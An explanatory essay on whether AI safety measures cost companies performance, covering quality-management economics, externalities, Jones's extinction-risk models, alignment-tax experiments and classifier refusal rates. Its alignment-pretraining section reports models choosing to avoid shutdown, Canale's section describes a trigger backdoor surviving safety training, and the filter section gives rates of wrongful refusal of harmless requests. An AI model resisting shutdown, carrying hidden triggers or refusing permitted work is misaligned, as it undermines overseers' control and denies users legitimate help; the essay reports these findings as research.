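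Deming's inspection rule shows how safety could pay for itself. Under the rule, a company checks every item if the error rate is higher than the cost of a check divided by the cost of a missed error. Suppose a company uses an agent to process 1,000 invoices, checking one costs $2, and a missed error costs $100. The threshold is then 2%. If the agent gets 3% of invoices wrong, leaving them unchecked would cost $3,000, so the company pays $2,000 to check them all. If a better agent gets 1% wrong, the company can leave the invoices unchecked, lose $1,000 to errors, and put its reviewers on other work. The improvement halves the combined cost of checks and missed errors, which makes the agent worth using for more jobs. For payments where a missed error costs $100,000, the threshold is 1 in 50,000, and the company would still check either agent's work.

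Customers also need a way to see that a product is reliable. Deming told manufacturers to show buyers their control charts as proof. Japanese memory chips are the usual example of what a reputation for reliability can be worth. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Meet Dr. Deming, Corporate America's Newest Guru* reports that American computer makers largely confirmed that Japanese firms had done a better job than American ones, which shocked people who had attributed Japan's success to cheap labour and subsidies.

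A buyer can learn about common errors from experience, but not about very rare ones. Baudin uses a rule from the mathematician Laplace: after L successes and no failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

(L + 1) / (L + 2)

if every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start. After 1,000 jobs without a disaster, the chance of one on the next job is therefore still about 1 in 1,000. An agent that causes a disaster once in 10,000 jobs and one that does so once in 10 million will probably both have perfect records at that point. Customers have no reason to pay more for the safer one if they can't tell which it is.

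Developers therefore benefit from trust when customers can see that a system is reliable and obedient. They can also benefit when the system refuses other people's requests that the buyer wants blocked, as when a school chooses a chatbot for its pupils, but not when it refuses the buyer's own requests.

### Tests and quick rollback

Software engineers apply the same reasoning to their own time. *Quality is Free*, published on The CTO Club, a trade site for technology managers, updates Crosby's argument by counting the hours lost to poor quality, since a programmer who is fixing bugs isn't building new features.

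Suppose a programmer spends one day on each change, and one change in five causes a failure that takes three days to repair. Each change then takes 1.6 days on average, so the programmer completes about 12 in a month of 20 working days. Automated tests that add 0.1 days per change and prevent half the failures reduce the average to 1.4 days, and the programmer completes about 14. If the tests add 0.4 days instead, the average rises to 1.7 days, above the 1.6 days without tests. In this example, tests save time only if they add less than 0.3 days per change, which is the average repair time they prevent.

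Rollback means restoring the last version that worked. The programmer still has to find the fault, but it no longer affects users, so a team can release a change with less proof that it is perfect. Deming similarly advised manufacturers to start on a pilot scale, expand only as the market allowed, and redesign the product as they learned. An AI developer can do the same by releasing a model to a few customers first. Survey data are needed to test whether software teams that release quickly have fewer failures.

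All of this depends on noticing a failure soon and being able to undo it. A developer can withdraw a model that gives wrong tax advice, but it can't withdraw instructions for a weapon that someone has already copied. Rolling back a model also doesn't help if a disaster is over before anyone reacts.

### If it paid, companies would already do it

Competition should already lead companies to adopt any safety measure that makes money. If one company profits from a measure, its rivals have to copy it or lose customers. RLHF seems to have spread this way, without any law requiring it. The measures that companies still resist are therefore more likely to be ones that cost them money.

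Deming answered that companies are often bad at seeing what pays. The Deming Institute's *Seven Deadly Diseases* lists an emphasis on short-term profits, which fear of takeovers and pressure from bankers and owners make worse. It also lists management by visible figures alone. An inspector's cost appears in the accounts, but the sales a happy customer brings do not. According to Vanguard Method, Deming thought such gains become apparent only over time.

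A whole industry can overlook a profitable practice for years, and Crosby said he had watched this happen. In *I'm the guru who was wrong*, an interview with Cabanis-Brewin (1997), he recalled managers who believed that making cars without defects would bankrupt them, because they imagined doing it through endless inspection and rework. He said he warned American carmakers in 1968 that they would lose customers to foreign rivals, and "they were very glad to get rid of me". This is his own account of being right, but the carmakers did lose those customers.

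Competition did eventually hurt the carmakers, so the objection holds in the long run. But competition may work too slowly for AI. According to Futurium, Japanese goods took about twenty years to earn their reputation for reliability. A developer that expects the race to be decided within a few years won't wait that long for safety to give it an advantage.

Arguing from hidden benefits is also risky, because nobody can show that safety earns more than it costs without measuring what it earns. Some of the costs are hidden too, such as the loss of customers who leave without complaining after a model refuses a harmless request.

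Futurium also attributes companies' neglect of safety to externalities. This may well be right, but it supports the objection that safety doesn't always pay for itself. A safety measure that protects only people outside the company doesn't pay for the company, so even a company that planned for the long term and measured its own costs and benefits perfectly would skip it.

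## The view that it depends, and what would count as evidence

A third view, mainly from economics, is that the first two are each right about different companies. A badly run company, like Team B in the earlier example, can improve both safety and output, while a well-run one, like Team A, has to give up some output for more safety. When other people bear part of the harm, a safeguard can be worth more to society than it costs and still lose money for the company that pays for it.

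### Why it matters how well a company is run

Researchers who study factories spent decades on a similar dispute, over whether a plant had to choose between low cost, high quality and fast delivery or could build up these strengths one after another. In 1998 Roger Schmenner and Morgan Swink combined the two ideas. A company's asset frontier is the best performance it could achieve with its existing plant and equipment, and its operating frontier is the best it can achieve with the way it currently runs them. If the two are far apart, better management can improve several of these strengths together, but as they get close, improving one makes another worse until the company invests in better equipment.

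Ashwini Nand, Singh and Power (2013) tested this on Australia's four major airlines in *Testing an integrated model of operations capabilities*. The airlines seemed to trade one strength for another when their two frontiers were close, and to improve several together when their asset frontiers were expanding. For airlines with a wide gap between the frontiers, the case that matters most here, the study found only indirect evidence of joint improvement. Because it covered four companies and used approximate measures, it provides only weak support for a general theory.

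There is also evidence against it. *Impact pathways* cites an analysis that pooled earlier studies and found no trade-offs, and concludes that none of these theories has robust confirmation. But if the pooled studies compared companies with one another, they could have missed a trade-off inside each company. Sarmiento, Sarkis and Byrne (2010) warn about this problem in *Manufacturing capabilities and performance*, where they ask researchers to test a theory at the level it describes.

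Economists had the same argument about pollution. Michael Porter claimed that well-designed environmental rules could make companies more competitive. Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, describe the traditional reply that a rule limits a company's options and so must reduce its profits. Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, looked at what pollution control had cost and found that the savings were "minuscule relative to control costs". They thought environmental rules should be judged by their benefits to society. By the same reasoning, an AI safeguard can be worth having even if it never pays for itself. AI companies may have more waste to remove than manufacturers did in 1995, but it would take measurements to show this.

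Poor controls can also keep a company from using a more capable AI system. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a company choosing between an older system and a more capable one. If the company's ability to govern AI lags too far behind, the upgrade adds more cyber risk than value, and the company is better off keeping the old system. With better controls, such a company could upgrade and gain performance. The result covers a single company with no rivals pressing it to upgrade.

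### When other people bear the loss

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and cuts the chance of a $100 million loss that year from 4% to 1%. The expected loss (the chance multiplied by the size) falls from $4 million to $1 million. The company that would pay for the safeguard bears only 40% of any loss, and its customers and the public bear the rest.

| | Society | Company |
|---|---|---|
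| Expected loss without the safeguard | $4.0 million | $1.6 million |
| Expected loss with the safeguard | $1.0 million | $0.4 million |
| Gain from the safeguard | $3.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Result | +$1.0 million | −$0.8 million |

The company declines to buy the safeguard, even though its calculations are correct. It would buy it if it bore more than two thirds of the loss, as it could under stricter liability, or if a government paid more than $0.8 million of the cost.

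The company would also buy the safeguard if it were badly run and the safeguard happened to fix the problem. If the new checks also saved $1 million of repeated work, the company's gain would rise to $2.2 million. A better-run rival without that repeated work would still decline to buy the safeguard.

A company usually bears a smaller share of the loss from the worst disasters, because it can't lose more than it is worth. A company worth $20 million bears at most 20% of a $100 million loss. Even in race models such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, those profits may be small compared with what everyone else loses.

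The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without their consent, for example, the psychological and social harm falls on the victim, not the developer. Several leading developers have adopted safety measures voluntarily, but the report finds limited evidence on how well these work in the long run.

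Even losses that stay within the industry may fall on a different company from the one best placed to prevent them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, only the agency's reputation suffers. Both the agency and the provider can pay for more safety training, and the provider's training helps every agency.

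In this model, competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because it has to bargain over its fee and keeps only part of the value it creates. If it charges a subscription and the agencies also do some training of their own, the provider collects this fraction of the safety data that would be best for the industry:

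φ^(1/(1−ρ))

Here φ is the provider's bargaining power and ρ measures how well its data carry over to the agencies' tasks, both between 0 and 1. If both are 0.5, the provider collects a quarter of the ideal amount of data. The agencies make up the shortfall, so their chatbots end up just as safe, but the industry pays more than it needs to.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes and assumes that more safety data never makes an AI system less useful, so it can't help settle whether safety training reduces capability. Its result that a minimum standard never reduces investment in safety contradicts *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, an earlier paper in which a weak standard can leave products less safe than no standard. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simplified cost formula and lack of competing customers. A regulator would need to know what safety work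 costs in practice before relying on either model.

### How much society should pay

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) treats performance as economic growth and asks how much extinction risk society should accept for it. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life for an average American at about six years' consumption. A 1% risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should go ahead. As people grow richer, they value life more highly relative to further consumption, and society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

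How long society should use AI depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth declines. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, if every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being has a ceiling, society should stop after four and a half years in one standard case, with 57% more consumption and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not start, because the risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, which outweighs the 10% gain. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up".

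Longer lives change the result more than wealth does. In a second version with a one-time risk, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is 4.9% if AI only speeds up growth and 29% if it also halves the death rate.

Neither version lets society spend money to make AI safer, but *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) adds this option. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person. That would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year for 20 years if the money removed the whole risk.

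The full model allows for spending that only partly works. Its baseline is a 1% chance of extinction within ten years, half of which society could avoid. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. With these values, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with other values, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". For scale, 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

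The baseline figure in this March 2025 version conflicts with its own value of life. At $10 million a life, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth about $33,000 a person, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000. The equations appear to include the protection from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. With all ten years of cost included, the best amount to spend is zero at a 1% risk and about 8% of GDP a year at a 5% risk, which is closer to what surveyed AI researchers give. The simulations use the same equations, so they probably overstate the case for spending too.

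The argument for large spending therefore requires either a higher risk than Jones's baseline or more effective safety work, and nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety work removes. The simulation percentages also reflect the ranges Jones chose, so 65% isn't the probability that spending is worthwhile. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also use standard cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Their argument doesn't rely on the interests of people in the far future.

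Jones's figures describe what society should pay, and no company would spend that much alone. Jones writes that the AI companies' actions have "huge externalities" and suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research. SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* reports that Jones has gone on leave to join The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Anthropic. Platypus Economics, a newsletter that explains the two papers, says Jones wrote both before the move.

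### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different expectations on five questions that researchers can study. One of the measures is the change failure rate, the share of software changes that cause a failure in production and need a fix or a rollback.

| Question | Safety costs speed | Safety pays for itself | It depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does safety training reduce a model's capability? | Yes, and more so as the safety target rises | No, because an aligned model follows instructions better | Crude methods lose a lot and good ones little, but a strict enough target always costs something |
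| Does faster AI-assisted coding make software less stable? | Yes, and the tests that prevent this slow teams down | No, because good tests make teams both faster and more stable | Better-run teams are faster and more stable, but each has a higher change failure rate if it pushes for more speed |
| Do checks help agents that run for a long time? | They make the work safer but reduce output | They increase output, because unchecked agents get worse | They increase output only on runs long enough for errors to spoil more work than the checks take |
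| Do checks help groups of agents? | They use up much of the time that extra agents save | They increase output, because errors spread between agents | They help most when agents rely on one another's work |
| Do incidents cost more than preventing them? | Not for a company in a race, which gains more from speed | Yes, for the company itself | Often for society, but for the company only if it bears enough of the loss |

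Not all supporters of these views have committed to these predictions, which extend their arguments to new questions. The conditional view is the hardest to prove wrong, because its supporters can attribute any improvement in both safety and performance to the company having been badly run, and any trade-off to its having been well run. A fair test has to measure how well a company is run before anyone sees the result.

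### How evidence can mislead

To measure a safeguard's effect, researchers need to know what would have happened without it, which they call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe how well Meta's Muse would have sold, or what harm it would have done, without the delay for safety work. A rival's model is a poor comparison because it differs in price, quality and much else.

Comparing incident counts requires knowing how much each system was used. Suppose one chatbot causes 30 harmful incidents in a year and another causes 10. If the first handled 30 million conversations and the second only 2 million, the second causes harm five times as often per conversation. A company that searches its records carefully will also find more incidents than one that doesn't search them.

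Good management can make speed look safer than it is. Suppose an experienced team releases 20 changes a week, of which 5% fail, and a disorganised team releases 5, of which 15% fail. A survey of both would find that the faster team has the lower failure rate. But suppose also that the experienced team's failure rate would rise to 8% if it released 30 changes a week. The survey would miss this trade-off between speed and stability because it measures each team at only one speed.

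Simulations let researchers put an agent through the same situation hundreds of times, which is rarely possible in a real office. If an agent deletes customer records in 5 of 100 simulated runs, the rate in a real office could still be very different. The agent might not have permission to delete anything there, or staff might make stranger requests than the researchers thought of. Shah and colleagues recommend comparing how much a design improves safety with how much it reduces performance on realistic tasks.

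A single run is weak evidence of how often something happens. An agent that fails one time in five will still pass a single demonstration 80% of the time. Even ten successful runs in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about one in four, since an agent with that rate would succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

Surveys by companies that sell safety products tend to reach satisfied customers. Suppose 1,000 businesses buy a monitoring tool and 600 cancel because it doesn't help. The seller surveys the other 400, and 320 say the tool saved them money. The seller can truthfully report that 80% of its customers say they saved money, although those 320 are only 32% of the businesses that bought the tool.

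Developers know more about their own systems than anyone else, but they decide what to measure and publish. A developer that reports using a tenth of its computing power for safety research has also decided which projects count as safety research. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. A developer's reports of its failures are more believable than its reports of its successes, because the developer has less reason to invent failures.

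### Stronger and weaker designs

If researchers carry them out equally well, some kinds of study deserve more trust than others on whether a safeguard costs performance:

| Rank | Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running one model on many real tasks, with the safeguard switched on or off at random | Misses rare harms and effects outside the test |
| 2 | Making the same comparison in a simulation | Real use may differ |
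| 3 | Following teams before and after they adopt a safeguard, alongside similar teams that don't | The two groups may differ in other ways |
| 4 | Following the same companies over time with no comparison group | Something else may have caused the change |
| 5 | Comparing different companies or products at one time | Good management may explain both safety and speed |
| 6 | Relying on a vendor's survey or a developer's summary without the underlying data | The source chooses what to ask and report |
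| 7 | Describing a single run or an anecdote | Shows only that something can happen |

The airline study by Ashwini Nand and colleagues uses the fourth design. Leike's comparison of DALL·E 2 with its rivals uses the fifth, and Deming's story of the cotton mill is an anecdote. The mathematical models of Tsoy, Gan and Jones don't belong in the ranking, because they contain no observations of a safeguard's effect. The order also depends on the claim, since one well-documented anecdote is enough to refute a claim that something never happens.

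Even with the best study design, it is hard to detect whether a safeguard reduces rare losses. In the earlier example, the safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million loss from 4% to 1%. If 100 companies used it and 100 similar ones did not, the first group would expect one such loss a year and the second four. By chance alone, the protected group would suffer at least as many losses as the unprotected group in about one year in eight. A single company would learn almost nothing from its own record, since even without the safeguard it would expect only one such loss in 25 years.

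Researchers can test claims about trained models and deployed systems with controlled experiments, such as running the same model with and without a filter. They can't run the AI industry twice, once with a slowdown and once without, so claims about the industry's pace have to rest on weaker study designs and theoretical models.

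## Does safety training make models less capable?

Researchers can check for an alignment tax by giving a model the same tests before and after safety training. In open models, whose weights anyone can download, safety training has reduced accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to half, depending mainly on the training method.

A model uses the same weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, to write a proof, fix a program or refuse a request. A training step that makes refusals more likely can also change weights that the model needs for algebra, so it loses some of its earlier ability. Safety training can also generalize too broadly, so that the model refuses harmless questions or stops reasoning about them too early.

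### Early findings

The first measurements are mostly of historical interest because developers have since replaced both the models and the methods. In 2022 OpenAI used human feedback to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, and it did worse than GPT-3 on some public language tests. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reports that OpenAI greatly reduced this decline by mixing in more of the original training. The same year, Anthropic found that similar training made models with fewer than about 10 billion weights less capable but improved models with 13 billion and 52 billion.

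In 2024 Lin and colleagues found that safety training made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Averaging the models' weights from before and after the training worked best of the remedies they tested, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some loss remained.

### A large loss in reasoning models

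Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested how safety training affects s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights. They compared two training sets, each with 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, and trained the model for five passes through each set. Every response in DirectRefusal consists of the same short thought and a flat refusal, while SafeChain responses include long reasoning before the refusal.

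The researchers tested accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). To measure safety, they asked 1,000 new harmful questions and had another model judge the answers.

| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
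| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Safety training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. The DirectRefusal examples all contain the same short thought, which probably trained the model to stop reasoning as well as to refuse. Reasoning training had also made the model less safe, more than tripling its share of harmful answers.

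Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two other 32-billion-weight models, a DeepSeek model and LIMO, measuring accuracy only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's accuracy by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by only 1 point, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO lost 8 points with SafeChain and became no safer.

These figures probably overstate what a careful developer would lose. The training sets contained only refusals, with no mathematics or ordinary conversation to keep other skills in use. DeepSeek reports that it trains for safety and reasoning together in the last stage. Some of the differences also involve only a few problems. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the 10-point drop for s1.1-32B after training on SafeChain amounts to three. The SafeChain paper had reported that the dataset improved reasoning on some tests.

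### Changing only what other tasks don't use

If the loss comes from overwriting, a developer could try to restrict safety training to changes that other tasks won't notice. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this with a method called NSPO, which they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations. It works in four steps:

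1. Run the model on 1,000 ordinary prompts about common sense, mathematics and code, and record the signals that enter its layers.
2. Find the directions that these signals hardly use. Together they form, approximately, the null space.
3. Have the model answer safety prompts several times each, let a second model score the answers, and calculate the change in weights that would make the better answers more likely.
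4. Remove the part of that change that lies outside the null space, apply the rest, and return to step 3.

If W is a layer's table of weights, K holds the recorded signals and Δ is the change, the fourth step makes ΔK equal to zero, so that

(W + Δ)K = WK

and the layer responds to ordinary prompts as it did before.

Suppose a layer has two weights, 3 and 2. An ordinary prompt gives it the input (1, 0), so the output is 3. A harmful prompt gives it (1, 1), so the output is 5, which safety training needs to lower. Without the restriction, a training step might subtract 1 from both weights. This would lower the harmful prompt's output to 3, but also lower the ordinary prompt's output to 2. NSPO would subtract 1 only from the second weight. The ordinary prompt's output would stay at 3, and the harmful prompt's output would fall to 4, only half as much as in the unrestricted step.

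Niu and colleagues tested NSPO on two small open models that had already learned to refuse many harmful requests:

| Test | Llama 3 8B, before and after | Qwen2.5 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 7.50% → 0.18% | 13.83% → 0.50% |
| Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | 34.15% → 16.81% | 41.88% → 19.54% |
| Mathematics, MATH | 27.55% → 27.10% | 74.80% → 75.05% |
| Programming, LiveCodeBench | 13.37% → 13.43% | 24.07% → 24.05% |
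| Following instructions, AlpacaEval | 96.15% → 93.23% | 94.35% → 94.33% |

After safety training with NSPO, Llama's largest loss on any of seven capability tests was 2.9 points, on the test of following instructions. Qwen lost no more than 0.04 points on any of them. With an older method, SafeRLHF, Qwen's score in mathematics fell from 75% to 45%, and its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench rose from 14% to 32%. A developer using SafeRLHF could have improved both safety and capability by switching to NSPO.

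Even so, NSPO involves a trade-off. Recording signals from 2,000 ordinary prompts instead of 500 preserved more of the model's capability but made it less safe, because the null space shrank and left less room for safety training. The capability tests also mostly cover mathematics, code and general knowledge, so they would be unlikely to show whether a model had started refusing harmless questions about poisons or locks.

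*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that other researchers working on reasoning models freeze the weights that matter most for reasoning, or take their safety examples from an existing reasoning model. Huang and colleagues' results give some reason to expect the choice of examples to help, because SafeChain's examples came from a DeepSeek model, and the DeepSeek model lost the least capability from training on them.

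### Alignment from the start of training

Researchers have now also measured how much capability models lose when alignment is built in from the beginning, as Aydin and colleagues proposed. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some models, about 1% of the training text consisted of invented documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and chooses what its developers would want.

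The researchers then described such situations to the models and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. A model trained without the extra documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, while a model trained with them chose it 9% of the time. The gap remained after the usual later training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were 34% without the documents and 9% with them.

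On seven capability tests, average accuracy fell from 49% to 45% when the documents appeared throughout training, and to 47% when they appeared only near the end. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax, but losses on some tests were larger. Late insertion lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 53% to 47%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about a fifth of its margin over guessing. Insertion throughout training lowered the score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, from 66% to 55%, where guessing would score 50%.

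Some of this may be due to chance. Training one model took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so the researchers couldn't repeat each version to see how much scores vary between runs. The safety result is also limited, because choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well as an agent.

### A geometric account of the tax

Developers usually discover the alignment tax, the capability a model loses through safety training, only after that training is done. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a way to predict it. A model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that a model becomes safer as its points move in one direction in this space, and better at a given task as they move in another. The task directions together span the capability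 subspace.

Young defines the tax rate as the squared projection of the safety direction onto that subspace:

τ = ‖Pv‖²

Here v is an arrow of length 1 in the safety direction, and P projects it onto the capability subspace, keeping only the part of v that lies in that subspace. With only one capability, at an angle α to safety, the tax rate is cos² α. The rate is 0 at 90 degrees, where the cosine is 0, and 0.25 at 60 degrees, where the cosine is 0.5.

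A rate of 0.25 doesn't mean that the model loses a quarter of its capability. If training can move the model only a limited distance B, the largest gain in safety that leaves capability unchanged is

B√(1 − τ)

which is 0.87B at a rate of 0.25. The developer can keep all of the capability by accepting 13% less safety than the maximum.

Squaring also removes the difference between help and harm, as Young's equations show when the model moves one unit straight towards safety:

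| Angle | Tax rate | Change in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 180° | 1 | −1 |

When the safety and capability directions are 60 degrees apart, capability improves along with safety, which is the negative tax that some alignment researchers hope for. Young writes that at a rate of 1 any gain in safety requires a loss of capability, but this is true only if the two directions are opposed. The rate measures how strongly safety and capability are linked, so a developer would also need the sign of the cosine to know whether to expect a loss.

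NSPO corresponds to moving only at right angles to the capability subspace. By Young's equations, such a move leaves capability unchanged at any tax rate, and a high rate would instead make the safety gains smaller. NSPO's small capability losses are therefore not evidence that the tax rate is low in current models, though Young treats them as such.

The theory also predicts that part of the tax will shrink as models grow, because larger models usually have more dimensions and unrelated skills no longer have to share directions. Another part should remain, because some skills inherently overlap with dangerous ones. Young expects the tax to nearly disappear for arithmetic and translation, but not for chemistry or persuasive writing.

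The theory assumes that the model is approximately linear, which is most plausible for small changes. Suppose that moving x units towards safety lowers a test score by 4x² points. The slope is zero at the starting point, so the theory predicts a tax rate of 0. Moving half a unit lowers the score by 1 point, which is close to the prediction, but moving three units lowers it by 36 points. A loss as large as the 31 points in Huang and colleagues' experiment may be well outside the range where the theory applies.

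Young points out that simple methods such as averaging weights work fairly well, which suggests that the range is not tiny. Young proposes a direct test but reports no experiments. Researchers would measure the angles, train the model, and then check whether the skills with the highest tax rates decline the most.

### Holding safety fixed as models grow

*SAVeR²* (2026), which presents a newer training method for reasoning models, defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training. By that definition, a method that leaves the model unchanged has no tax. SafeChain's tax on the DeepSeek model looks low partly because SafeChain removed so little harm there.

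Canale avoids this problem by setting a safety target first, such as at most 5% risky answers, and measuring the capability a model loses in reaching it. His framework then describes how the burden of reaching a target grows with the size of the model:

B = a · N^α

B is the burden, N is the model's size, and a and α are numbers to estimate for each kind of fault. If α is 0.5, a model 100 times larger needs 10 times the safety effort. Assuming the total budget grows in proportion to model size, safety then takes a shrinking share of it. If α is above 1, that share grows.

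Canale's own experiments measure the computing needed to reach a target, but not yet the capability lost. He applied the same corrective training for three faults to seven Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and required each to stay within 2 points of its original MMLU score.

| Fault | Estimated α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Giving false answers | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 |
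| Stating risky aims, such as seeking power | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| Agreeing with whatever view the user states | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 |

An α of 0.48 means that a model ten times larger needs about three times as much corrective computing. The estimate for agreeing with the user includes two runs that Canale added later at the largest size. It is too uncertain to show whether correcting that fault takes a smaller share of computing as models grow.

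The MMLU requirement gives indirect evidence that safety training can reduce capability. The smallest model lost capability during correction and met its target in only one of six runs on false answers and risky aims. This fits Anthropic's 2022 finding that small models lose the most capability.

The figure for false answers is low largely because larger models gave fewer false answers to begin with, so they had less to correct. When Canale instead set each model a target of halving its own starting rate, α rose from 0.09 to 0.57, with both values measured in the same way.

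He also gave five models a hidden fault that made them misbehave whenever a prompt contained a trigger. Trainers who knew the trigger could remove the fault with at most 256 examples. When they didn't know the trigger, 4,096 examples of safety training failed to remove the fault from four of the five models. A model can therefore meet a fixed safety target and still have faults that nobody thought to measure.

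### What small models can show about frontier models

The most capable models, called frontier models, are much larger than those in most of these experiments, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments on them without their weights from before safety training. There is still reason to expect frontier models to lose some capability, since they also use the same weights for safe behavior and other tasks. The finding that crude training can do great damage also applies to them, at least as a warning. The percentages don't apply, because frontier developers use more data and more elaborate training.

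Extending a trend from small models to large ones is also risky. Suppose a company has two faults to correct. In a small model, the first takes 90 units of effort, which grows with α = 0.5, and the second takes 10 units, which grows with α = 1.5. Around that size, the total effort grows with an α of about 0.6, which would predict 1,585 units for a model 100 times larger. The real total would be 10,900 units, because the second fault alone would take 10,000.

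Canale's data show signs of this. For false answers, α is −0.05 across models of all sizes and 0.63 among those with at least 7 billion weights, although the second estimate is very uncertain. He makes no claim about frontier models. The older findings and Young's theory suggest that the tax shrinks as models grow, but a developer would have to measure it on the full-size model to know.

### Filters and the requests they wrongly refuse

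A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put safeguards around it. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. The prototype needed a lot of extra computing and refused too many harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the improved 2025 version used 23.7% more computing than the model alone and refused a further 0.38% of harmless queries. Anthropic estimated the increase in computing from 1,000 real exchanges on Claude.ai, its chat service, according to the accompanying research paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

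The successor runs a light check on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a second check that needs more compute. Suppose the first check takes 1 unit of compute, the second takes 50, and 2% of exchanges go on to the second. The average is then 2 units per exchange instead of 50. Some of the light checks in Anthropic's system use signals that the main model has already computed while writing its answer, which avoids running another large model.

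*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the new system refuses 0.05% of production traffic. This is probably a large improvement, but the two refusal rates aren't directly comparable because the 2025 figure counts additional refusals of harmless queries. The paper also reports a 40-fold cut in computing, but the comparison is with one of the team's own single-stage classifiers, not the 2025 system, so dividing 23.7% by 40 would not give the new overhead. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

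An average over all traffic can hide high costs for some users. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Claude models handle biological sequences, some of which encode toxins:

| Model | Refused toxins | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 would refuse more than a third of a biologist's harmless requests in this work, even if almost nobody else noticed any refusals. Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many requests involving toxins but made about a sixth as many wrongful refusals, so much of Sonnet's wrongful refusal was avoidable. The table counts only refusals to engage with a request, so Haiku's zeros don't show whether it recognised the toxins.

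### One model with two levels of safeguards

A comparison between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is much better controlled than one between rival companies' products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on LessWrong, judges that even with those safeguards, Fable was the most capable public model at release by a sizable margin.

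The two versions share the same weights, so any consistent difference in their scores on the same tests should come from the safeguards. Comparing them can't show how safety training affects capability, because both versions have been through it.

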